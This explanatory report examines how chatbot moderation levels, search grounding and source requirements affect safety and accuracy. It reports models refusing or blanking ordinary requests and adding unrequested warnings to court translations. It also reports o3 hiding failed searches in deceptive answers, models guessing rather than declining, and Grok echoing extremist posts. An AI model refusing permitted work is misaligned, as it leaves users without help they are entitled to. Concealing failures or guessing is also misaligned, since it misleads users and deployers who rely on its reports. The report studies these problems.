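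A person in crisis may get no reply from a chatbot. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models three times each on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which clinicians wrote the users' messages. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts. The blanks arrived in under three seconds, compared with about 17 for real answers, and carried a content-filter flag. The researchers couldn't tell whether Anthropic or the service that relayed the requests ran the filter.

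The blanks had little to do with how much danger the user was in. Attempts ended in a blank 34% of the time in conversations where the user became increasingly agitated, 21% where trauma triggered the user's distress, and less than 1% where the user was planning suicide. The trauma figure is probably the closest evidence here on what happens when people try to tell a chatbot about abuse, though not all trauma involves abuse.

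Courts also handle descriptions of abuse. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court uses language models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five similar models on 100 passages from the court's public rulings, most of them about sexual offences or crimes against children. GPT-OSS 20B refused 15% of summary requests and 7% of translation requests. Llama 3.3 70B refused about 7% of both. Gemma 4 31B almost never refused, but it added a warning or comment to more than a quarter of its translations. A clerk could take these additions as an attempt to influence the court's view of the case. Qwen3 32B neither refused nor added comments. The refusals and comments came from the models' own training, so a looser moderation level would not have prevented them.

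Microsoft lets users turn off Copilot Chat's harm filter so they can do work such as content moderation, investigations, law enforcement and legal review. A user who turns the filter off can't turn it back on in the same conversation.

The evidence on history and fiction consists mostly of single examples. One prompt in the test by Hu and colleagues stated that the thumbscrew was a torture instrument first used in early modern Europe. GPT-4 agreed and explained how the device crushed fingers, and the annotators rated this answer as medium violence. A filter that gave the same rating would block an ordinary history lesson at the middle threshold, and under the test's scoring the block would count as harm prevented. In another case, the filter flagged an answer rebutting the claim that Hindus are less intelligent than other people.

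Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, placed a filter called Jev in front of a small model. Jev blocked the question "What is suicide?" When they set it to check some of the answers instead, it allowed that question but blocked the answer to a question about staging a massacre for a TV show.

Loosening the filters doesn't always stop refusals. In April 2026, Mujtaba reported in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters* that a model refused requests as ordinary as booking a medical appointment, with the violence and self-harm filters at their loosest. Forum users variously blamed a fixed safety layer, the jailbreak detector and a more restrictive new model. The refusals apparently stopped when Mujtaba moved the model to a different data-centre region, which none of those explanations would have predicted.

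Repeating a request sometimes helps to show whether a filter or the model itself blocked the answer. In *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), a medical question-answering system lost 11 cases to a filter and eight to the model's own refusals. Retries usually got past the filter but not the refusals. The blank replies in *DistressBench* were more persistent, however, and 46 conversations ended in one on all three attempts.

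A blank reply doesn't prove that a filter acted, either. *IatroBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on medical questions worded both as a physician would ask them and as a layperson would. The model gave blank replies to 73 of the 220 physician versions and to none of the lay versions. The researchers hadn't saved the reason codes, so they couldn't tell whether a filter had acted or the model had used up its text allowance before writing anything visible.

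### Whether a strict setting makes answers more accurate

An older Microsoft help page, *Manage and test your agent-facing copilot*, says that answers are "more relevant" at a higher moderation level, while a lower level produces more answers that may be "irrelevant or undesirable". The current page for Copilot Studio says only that the highest level generates fewer answers and restricts harmful content more strictly. The troubleshooting article that warns of "less accurate or relevant" answers at lower levels seems closer to the older description.

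The current description fits what a harm filter does. The older setting may also have controlled a relevance check, in which case both descriptions were right when Microsoft wrote them. But the older page doesn't mention such a check.

A harm filter doesn't check whether a statement is true, so dangerous advice can get past it. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer, "Yes, you can safely take these cold and flu capsules with your paracetamol tablets." If the capsules also contain paracetamol, the advice could lead to an overdose. But the sentence contains nothing hateful, sexual or violent, so it could pass at every moderation level.

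A filter that only blocks also leaves the wording of the remaining answers unchanged. It can alter the measured error rate only by changing which questions get an answer. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a stricter filter would block ten of those answers. Measured accuracy then depends on which ten it blocks and how the tester counts them:

| Answers the filter blocks | Accuracy if blocks don't count | Accuracy if blocks count as errors |
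|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| Five correct, five wrong | 83% | 75% |
| Ten correct | 78% | 70% |

A strict filter therefore raises accuracy among the answered questions only if the answers it blocks are wrong more often than average. This could happen if the chatbot is weak on sensitive subjects, but the same filter would lower accuracy for a chatbot that handles those subjects well.

Moderation can greatly reduce a model's measured accuracy. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a test made of puzzles hidden in stories, a filter blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered, several of which were among the hardest in the set. If blocks count as errors, its average score is about 2%.

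Blocked replies can also reverse a ranking. In *DistressBench*, which scores a blank reply as zero, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.716 and its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 0.694. But on the 668 conversations where both models replied, Fable 5.1 scored lower, 0.726 against 0.749. Rein and colleagues conclude that Fable 5.1 led overall because it returned fewer blanks, not because its replies were better. A deployer who sees a score rise after changing the moderation level should check whether the number of answers also changed.

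### How much harm a loose setting adds

With the filter off, the number of harmful answers depends on how many harmful requests arrive and how often the model complies. In the test by Hu and colleagues, unfiltered GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 gave harmful answers to only 37 of the 618 harmful prompts (6%). They also gave harmful answers to nine harmless prompts, if the account of the thumbscrew counts as harmful.

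Cognetti and Krishnamachari used a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Without a filter, it answered 527 of 720 harmful prompts. One of the researchers read 40 of those answers and found 34 to be harmful, which suggests that about 62% of all the harmful prompts produced harmful answers. With the Jev filter, the chatbot answered only 17 of the harmful prompts, but it also failed to answer 27 of 250 harmless questions, up from three.

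At these rates, 1,000 harmful requests would produce about 60 harmful answers from the stronger models and about 620 from the weaker one. The two studies used different prompts and definitions of harm, so the comparison is rough, but differences in method are unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. Switching off the filter is therefore reckless with the weaker kind of model, though only a modest risk with the stronger kind.

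Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-5 on 5,654 prompts from ToxicChat, a public collection of messages that people sent to a chatbot. Human labellers had marked 746 of the prompts as toxic. Without a filter, GPT-5 gave 75 toxic answers, according to an automatic grader. A small open filter on both prompts and answers reduced toxic answers to 11 and useful answers from 5,416 to 4,704. GPT-5 gave few toxic answers even without the filter, so the filter removed about 11 useful answers for each toxic one it stopped.

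A large or well-known model isn't necessarily safer for every kind of harm. It may refuse to explain how to build a bomb but still be a bad companion for a lonely user. *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) covers chatbots that act as friends or partners. Without supervision, GPT-4.1 produced concerning content in 16% of conversations, compared with 14% for Gemma 3 1B, a tiny model, and 10% for Llama 4 Scout. A supervising system called SHIELD halved GPT-4.1's rate to 8% and reduced Gemma's to 3%. Across all the models, it wrongly flagged 22 of 433 appropriate conversations.

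The tests by Hu and colleagues and by Cognetti and Krishnamachari used single messages and did not include users who try for hours to get past a chatbot's refusals. A model's own refusals may weaken over a long conversation, so the low rates for GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 probably understate the risk of running without a filter.

### Harm in deployed chatbots

There seems to be no well-documented case of serious harm after a deployer lowered a chatbot's moderation level, and the best-known incidents have other causes. Such cases may still exist, because companies seldom publish their filter settings.

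In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. When users posted extremist views, Grok echoed them. xAI said the underlying model was not at fault and that it had removed the old code. Grok could produce these posts without anyone loosening a filter, though a harm filter on its posts might have stopped the most explicit ones.

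Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. If that is right, a stricter threshold would have flagged more messages without leading to any intervention.

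In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Raine had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day of the lawsuit, the company had publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It also said that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and failed to block content they should have blocked.

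Other lawsuits have followed. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in one week of October 2026.

It can be reasonable to flag a message without blocking it. *The Goldilocks Zone* tested five chatbots with 30 suicide-related queries. ChatGPT attached a policy-violation notice to 17 of its responses, but 29 of the 30 contained supportive content. Ending the conversation at every flag would have blocked at least 16 supportive replies. However, none of ChatGPT's responses included a crisis hotline number. Google's Gemini gave a hotline number 29 times but supportive content only six times. Only Bing Copilot delivered harmful content, in eight responses, mostly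 through web pages it linked to.

A flag could instead trigger a hotline number, a handover to a person or a safer version of the answer. Hu and colleagues tested safer versions by having a small model rewrite the 120 answers that the filter had flagged. The filter passed 117 of the rewrites, and human reviewers judged all 117 harmless and relevant. But in some conversations related to self-harm, the rewrite left out a crisis hotline that the original answer had included.

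## How much does grounding improve accuracy, and which errors remain?

Giving a model search results or documents usually makes its answers more accurate. The gain is largest for recent or obscure facts, where search can raise a chatbot's accuracy from about 50% to more than 90%. The gain is smaller and less reliable for detailed questions about law, medicine or research. When a chatbot with search gets the news wrong, it has usually found the wrong page or no useful page. A chatbot may also cite a real page that doesn't support what it wrote, which is hard to notice without opening the link.

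### Why retrieved text helps

A model's training data doesn't include information published after training ends, so a pharmacy's chatbot can't reliably tell customers that the shop will close early this Friday unless it searches the website where the pharmacy announced it.

Obscure facts cause a different problem. The adult dose of paracetamol appears in many training texts, and models usually get it right. The dose of a rarely prescribed drug may appear only a handful of times, which can be enough to produce a confident guess. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of factual errors in conversation, compared questions about obscure artworks and research papers with questions about invented ones. The models made up details about the obscure items more often than about the invented ones, where they were more likely to admit ignorance. Fan and colleagues suspect that real but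 obscure items leave some trace in the training data, so guesses are sometimes right. With retrieval, the model can use the paper's text instead of relying on what it retained from training.

Retrieved text also gives the model something to copy. When the leaflet is in its input, the model can give the maximum dose by repeating "eight tablets in 24 hours". Without the leaflet, it has to reconstruct the dose from memory, and a slightly wrong number looks just as convincing as the right one.

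*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) tested whether models could spot and correct false statements. Search results consistently improved their performance, and weaker models gained the most. Even with search, they could trail the best models working without it.

### The same model with and without search

Two of OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, report progress on accuracy but don't isolate the effect of search. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra makes substantially fewer factual errors than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations in which users had reported an error. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes similar progress on difficult medical, legal and financial questions. The text of neither card compares results with search on and off, so the newer models may recall facts better, use search better or both.

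Better comparisons come from two research teams in early 2026 and from OpenAI's card for GPT-5, published in 2025.

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots, including Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, on BBC stories from the same day. Over two weeks in February 2026, they asked 2,100 multiple-choice questions in six languages. One question asked which city had hosted the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. The researchers then asked the same models the questions about the US and Canada again with web search switched off.

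SimpleQA is a set of questions with short, settled answers. OpenAI ran it without web access on GPT-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, and Fan and colleagues give the model's score with web search. Another test, FActScore, asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI had its o3 model split each biography into separate claims and check them online. Two charts, OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, give the results. (A hallucination is a plausible statement that a model has made up.)

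*HalluHard* has 950 opening questions about law, medical guidelines, research and programming. A second model plays the user and generates two follow-up questions. In the first three areas, the tested model must cite a source for its factual claims, and an automatic judge looks up the source and checks whether it supports the claim. In programming, the judge checks for software packages and functions that don't exist.

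| Test | Model | What the figures count | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5-thinking | Correct answers | 55% | 95% |
| Same-day news, US and Canada | Commercial chatbots | Correct answers | 51–61% | 89–97% |
| Biographies | GPT-5-thinking | False claims | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Biographies | o3 | False claims | 24.2% | 5.7% |
| *HalluHard* | Claude Opus 4.5 | Hallucinations | 60.0% | 30.2% |
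| *HalluHard* | GPT-5.2-thinking | Hallucinations | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search helps about as much with same-day news as it could with any subject, because the events took place after the models had finished training. Without search, the models still answered more than half the questions correctly. Random guessing among five options would have scored 20%, and the models could often infer the answer from background in their training data. Grok 4 depended most on search. Its accuracy fell by 46 percentage points without it, compared with 31 for GPT-5.

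The chatbots averaged 87% accuracy on one day's multiple-choice questions, but only about 71% when Suzgun and colleagues had them answer the same questions in their own words. The ranking of the chatbots didn't change. People who use a chatbot don't give it five answers to choose from, so the lower figure is probably closer to what they experience.

Search removed about three-quarters of both models' false claims in the biographies. This was a large improvement for o3, but GPT-5-thinking made few errors even without search. On one set of questions about broad concepts, search lowered GPT-5-thinking's error rate only from 1.1% to 0.7%, because there is little to correct on well-documented subjects.

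*HalluHard* counts a true claim as a hallucination if its citation fails. Without search, the model has to cite from memory, so Claude Opus 4.5's 60% hallucination rate does not necessarily mean that 60% of its facts were wrong. Some of the improvement with search comes from finding real references rather than getting more facts right.

The effect also varied by subject. Search cut Opus 4.5's error rate on medical guidelines from 85.6% to 29.2%, but its rate on programming rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate on programming fell from 32.2% to 15.8% with search. Deployers therefore can't assume that search will help by a similar amount, or at all, with a different model or subject.

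Chatbots that can browse the web still make errors in everyday use. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* reports that, on prompts typical of ChatGPT conversations, 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were wrong and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. For the older GPT-4o, the figures were 12.9% and 20.6%, so the choice of model made a large difference even when both could search. An automatic grader judged the claims, and human reviewers agreed with it 75% of the time, so differences of a point or two mean little.

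### How a chatbot with search still gets the answer wrong

Suzgun and colleagues sorted all 1,497 errors in their news test by cause.

| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Found nothing relevant, or too little | 38.8% |
| Found a related page with different details | 32.7% |
| Gave an answer in a form the test couldn't score | 9.2% |
| Overrode the page with its own reasoning or beliefs | 8.2% |
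| Attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 4.5% |
| Found the right page but misread it | 3.3% |
| Confused dates or used outdated information | 1.8% |
| Dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 1.5% |

Three models voted on the cause of each error and all agreed only a little more than half the time, so the shares are approximate, but the overall pattern is clear enough. More than 70% of the errors arose before the model being tested had the right text, and few came from misreading the right page.

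Answering from a related page with different details is the most misleading of these failures. A BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews. Chatbots asked about the article found English pages that gave 10–12% and answered from those. Such an answer is faithful to its source and might be correct for a different year or definition of a sailor, but it is wrong for the question.

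A pharmacy chatbot could easily have the same problem. If a parent asks about the dose for a six-year-old and the system retrieves the adult leaflet, the model may copy the adult dose accurately, and a groundedness check would pass the answer.

The problem was worse in Hindi. The chatbots answered 79% of the Hindi questions correctly, compared with 89–91% for each of the other services, and their Hindi answers cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. Part of the gap may not be due to language. The researchers sent every question from servers in the US, which may have pushed English pages up the search results, and BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which the chatbots did worse on in every language. The models wrote fluent Hindi, so a deployer who tests only a chatbot's fluency in the customers' language could miss its lower accuracy.

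Chatbots sometimes relied on their own knowledge instead of the source page, which accounted for 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors and 6–10% of the other chatbots' errors. Occasionally the model may have been right to do so. For example, a BBC article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as a rounded 2,500 miles, and the test marked the more exact figure of 4,096 kilometres as wrong.

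Suzgun and colleagues think the table's small figure for outdated information is too low, because many mix-ups over dates were counted in the category for related pages. The test also provides little evidence about false pages. The BBC is a reliable outlet that search engines index well, and a chatbot that relies on less prominent sources would probably do worse.

#### Mistakes in the question

Chatbots with search do much worse when the question contains a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues took a set of news questions and changed one detail in each. One question was how much of a policy plan the White House had carried out "according to the Heritage Foundation", although the figure came from a different organisation. To answer correctly, a chatbot had to reject the false detail or recover the true facts.

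All four chatbots in this part of the study scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions, but when a question contained a false detail, Grok 4's accuracy fell to 70% and GPT-5's to 19%. GPT-5 accepted the false detail 64% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 20%. Suzgun and colleagues argue that the models assume the user's version of events is true and then look for material that fits it. If they are right, search supplies evidence for the mistake.

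The researchers wrote these questions to mislead, and each chatbot answered only about 100 of them, so the figures don't predict how often ordinary users' mistakes cause errors. But people do misremember things, and a customer might ask, "The leaflet says ten tablets a day, so can I take five now and five tonight?" The safe answer corrects the number before addressing the timing.

#### When search doesn't run

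Search can also fail, such as when the service is down, and the model may then answer from memory without saying that it couldn't look anything up. OpenAI gave its models browsing tasks with broken tools and judged 61% of o3's responses deceptive, compared with 11% of GPT-5-thinking's. In a similar test for the 2026 card, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention a missing search tool about a tenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer models are much better at disclosing these failures, but a deployer who relies on search still needs to know when it stops working.

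### Legal research and other closed collections

A closed collection, such as a law publisher's database or the pharmacy's own leaflets, keeps out unreliable websites. It doesn't guarantee good answers.

The best-known evidence, now dated, comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters were selling to lawyers in 2024. The tools search the companies' own legal databases before answering. Each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or if its source didn't support it.

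Fan and colleagues took most of the legal questions in *HalluHard* from this study and tested newer models on them. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on legal questions from 44.8% to 33.0%. It didn't help GPT-5.2-thinking, whose rate went from 33.5% to 35.6%. That small increase is probably noise, because changing only how long the model reasoned moved its rate between 25.7% and 33.5%.

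These models searched the open web, and Fan and colleagues counted individual claims instead of whole answers, so their results don't show whether today's legal products have improved. But the results suggest that lack of access to text isn't the main reason legal questions are difficult. One test question asks whether a witness in an assault trial can repeat in court what the defendant, a mechanic, told him the night before the crime, which was that he was about to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. A search can easily find the hearsay rule, but the model still has to apply it to the mechanic's statement.

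Another way to separate reading from searching is to give the model the right document, as one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a Google benchmark, does. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6% and o3 36.2%. Since the models didn't have to search, the lost points must come from how they used the document or how the benchmark judged them. The newer Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it did much better on questions that required search (83.8%, up from 63.9%). A deployer with a small, well-kept set of documents may care more about the document score than the search score.

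### How often citations support the claims

Users who want to check an answer depend on its citations, but researchers who compare claims with the pages cited for them find many mismatches.

SourceCheckup (2025), one of the first large audits of this kind, examined medical answers. According to Suzgun and colleagues' summary, it found that 30–50% of individual statements lacked adequate support. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited search chatbots and "deep research" systems, which search for longer and write full reports. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. The deep research systems were less overconfident and could cite thoroughly, but many of their statements still lacked support.

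Search prevents most bad references, meaning ones that don't exist or that the model describes wrongly. On research questions in *HalluHard*, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2-thinking and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claims that the cited source didn't back up remained more common. Their share fell only from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2-thinking, but from 83.9% to 29.5% for Opus 4.5.

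Fan and colleagues give an example of this failure. A model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper, but SimpleQA uses questions whose answers should not change over time. The paper is real and the details of the reference were correct, so checking only that the link worked would not have caught the error.

Some errors remain because search results often contain just a title and a few lines. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so they may have guessed the papers' contents from the titles. GPT-5.2-thinking cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 more often cited encyclopaedic pages, and Fan and colleagues think this explains much of the difference between the two models. If so, deployers could improve accuracy somewhat by storing documents in a form the system can read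 in full.

Chatbots can also repeat incorrect references. Between 3% and 20% of those in a first answer appeared again later in the same conversation, because the model bases new answers partly on its earlier ones.

*OpenBioRQ* (2026) reports newer figures from a harder task, unsolved questions in biomedical research. An automatic judge checked whether each real paper a model cited supported the claim it was cited for.

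| Model | Citations checked | Supports the claim | Supports it partly | Wrong paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% |
| All three | 4,649 | 37.4% | 46.7% | 15.9% |

Whether this is alarming depends on how partial support (the middle column) is counted, since 84% of the citations were acceptable if it counts as a success but only 37% if it counts as a failure. The share of wrong papers also depended on the judge, falling from 15.9% to 10.6% when Claude Opus did the judging. GLM-5.1 had too few citations to say much about it.

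A citation can still mislead when the source supports only part of a sentence. The pharmacy's chatbot might write, "Take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours, and avoid alcohol completely," and link to a leaflet that gives the limit but doesn't mention alcohol. The link makes the advice about alcohol look as official as the tablet limit.

Audits also differ in what they count as a failure. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) counts a dead link as invented only if the Internet Archive holds no copy of the page, since real pages disappear too. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) uses an automatic checker that is instructed not to accept a claim if its numbers appear on the cited page but refer to different things.

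Deployers can't reliably judge a chatbot's accuracy by how often it cites sources. In the news test, GPT-5 cited at least one source in 97.8% of its responses but came fifth of six in accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of responses, and came third. Six chatbots are too few to rule out a weak relationship between citation rate and accuracy.

### News answers and false claims on the open web

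A chatbot that searches the open web draws on whatever people have published there. The two best-known sets of figures on how this affects its answers come from public broadcasters and from NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, and both sets are easy to misread.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, reports how journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. They found serious sourcing faults, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing.

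For a reader who wants to know whether the facts are right, the 20% figure is more relevant than the 45%, which people often misquote as the share of wrong answers. Even the 20% includes outdated details in answers that may be mostly correct. The broadcasters have good reason to care about attribution, since a chatbot that credits them with something they didn't report damages their reputation. The EBU and BBC toolkit that accompanies the study lists invented links and stories credited to the wrong publisher among the common errors.

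The study had no comparison without search, so it can't be used to determine whether search made the answers better or worse. The EBU and BBC report some improvement since an earlier BBC study but caution that the results aren't directly comparable. Accuracy looked better in the 2026 test by Suzgun and colleagues, where four of the six chatbots scored above 90%, but that test used multiple-choice questions and didn't have journalists judge the sourcing.

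#### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares how ten chatbots handled false claims in August 2024 and August 2025. Between those dates, the chatbots gained real-time web search and stopped declining to answer. The first two rows of this table are NewsGuard's figures, and the other two are derived from them.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 |
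|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |
| False share of the answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots repeated false claims nearly twice as often, but they also corrected them more often. Much of the change came from the chatbots answering questions they had previously declined, but the share of answers that repeated false claims also rose.

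Whether the chatbots improved depends on how serious a failure non-responses are. A NewsGuard report from June 2025 includes both false claims and non-responses in its "fail rate". By that measure the chatbots improved, with the rate falling from 49% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. The extra corrections help readers who want to know whether a rumour is true, but readers more worried about the spread of propaganda will focus on the 35%.

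NewsGuard attributes the rise in false answers to web search. This is plausible because false stories about breaking news can spread before reliable reports appear, so a search may return little else. According to The Decoder, Russian propaganda networks also target chatbots. In one false story that NewsGuard tested in 2025, the leader of Moldova's parliament compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep.

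But besides adding search, the companies had made their chatbots answer more prompts, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Answering more often can produce more right and more wrong answers even without search. In Anthropic's tests on factual questions without sources, its Mythos 5.1 model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Separating the two causes would require testing the same chatbots with search switched off, which NewsGuard's comparison doesn't include.

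The choice of prompts matters even more. According to Euronews (2025), NewsGuard took ten false claims and wrote three prompts about each. A neutral prompt asks about the claim, a leading prompt assumes that it is true, and a malicious prompt is designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards. Two-thirds of the prompts push the chatbot towards the false claim, and a failure on a malicious prompt is as much compliance with a harmful request as a factual mistake. The chance that an ordinary question about the news gets a false answer is probably much lower than the 35% measured with these prompts.

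The results for single chatbots are also uncertain, because each chatbot received only 30 prompts and one response moves its score by more than three percentage points. Claude's 10% in August 2025 means three false responses and Gemini's 16.67% means five, so the difference could easily be chance. Perplexity's decline is too large to dismiss as chance. It corrected every false claim in August 2024 but repeated nearly half of those it was given in August 2025.

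NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of just over 28% for January 2026, across 11 chatbots and ten false claims. That may be an improvement on 35%, but the claims change from one audit to the next, and with only ten, two or three easier ones could account for the difference.

In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard compared chatbots with search engines, which people often use instead. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge a false story at all, and a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The chatbots failed less often. This is encouraging because the test for search engines was fairly lenient, since one accurate link was enough to pass even if few people would click on it.

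### Trust in citations

In an experiment for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted chatbot answers more when they came with citations, even when the citations were random. Ding, Facciani and colleagues showed participants answers with no citations, one or five. Some of the citations were relevant and others random. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

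Li and Aral also found, in *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), that links raised trust in AI search results even when the links were wrong or invented. Their randomised experiment used a nationally representative US sample.

Both experiments measured what people reported about an answer on a screen, and someone about to take a medicine may well be more careful. The results still matter for the grounding setting, because requiring citations immediately makes answers look more trustworthy, even if the search or the documents are too poor to make them so.

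Higher accuracy may also discourage users from checking answers. Suzgun and colleagues point out that people rely more on a system that fails 5% of the time than on one that fails 30%. The best chatbot in their test, Gemini 3 Flash, answered about one in every 22 questions wrong, and few users would open 22 links to find that one error.

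## What changes when a chatbot may answer without a source?

Letting a chatbot answer without a source usually gives users more correct answers and more wrong ones. The setting matters most when a search finds nothing useful, because the chatbot must then either decline or answer from its training. Some of today's best models guess more than half the time when they can't answer a question correctly, while others almost always decline. Requiring a source reduces guessing but doesn't end it. In one test, a model under strict instructions still answered 39% of the questions that its documents didn't cover, and most of those answers were wrong.

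### When the search finds nothing

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's chatbot, "Can I give these paracetamol tablets to my dog?" The leaflets deal only with people, so the search finds nothing about dogs. In grounded-only mode, the chatbot should decline to answer. If it may answer without a source, it can warn that paracetamol can poison dogs and suggest calling a vet. Almost any current model can do this from its training.

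Another customer asks whether the pharmacy will open on a public holiday. The pharmacy has never published the answer, on its website or anywhere else, so training can't help and any definite reply is a guess.

Ungrounded answers are most useful for widely known facts and least useful for facts about the deployer's own business, such as prices and opening hours. The setting applies to both kinds of fact. Microsoft's *Add knowledge to an agent* advises switching general knowledge off when an agent should answer only from what the deployer supplied.

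General knowledge can also keep a deployer's fallback from running. In a support article, Microsoft describes an agent that answered unrecognised questions from its training instead of triggering the topic meant for them. If the pharmacy had written a fallback message offering a call with a pharmacist, its customers might never see it.

### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that guessing starts in the first stage of training and persists through the later stages because tests reward it. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

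In the first stage of training, a model learns patterns from a huge amount of text. It rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow patterns, so a date that appears only once in the text looks much like any other plausible date. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that a model should make errors even if its training text contains none. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

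Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

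"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in advance. A test would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and would deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for each mistake. At t = 0.9, the model loses nine points for a mistake, so guessing raises its expected score only if it has a better than 90% chance of being right.

Even when a chatbot can search, a test that scores answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing if the search fails. A model developed with such tests may therefore guess after a failed search, when a deployer wants it to decline.

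This argument explains why guessing persists, but it doesn't show how much of any one model's guessing comes from tests. Some scoring has begun to change. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) gives avoiding wrong guesses a 5% weight in its overall ranking of models, compared with 10% for factual accuracy on the same questions.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a test called AA-Omniscience. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. They designed the questions so that only an expert would know the answers. The models get no documents or search tools, and are instructed that declining is better than being wrong, so they should answer only if they are confident.

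The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model didn't answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly correct + declined)

The table gives the rates for several models from autumn 2026. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Company | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
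| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | Max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 4% |

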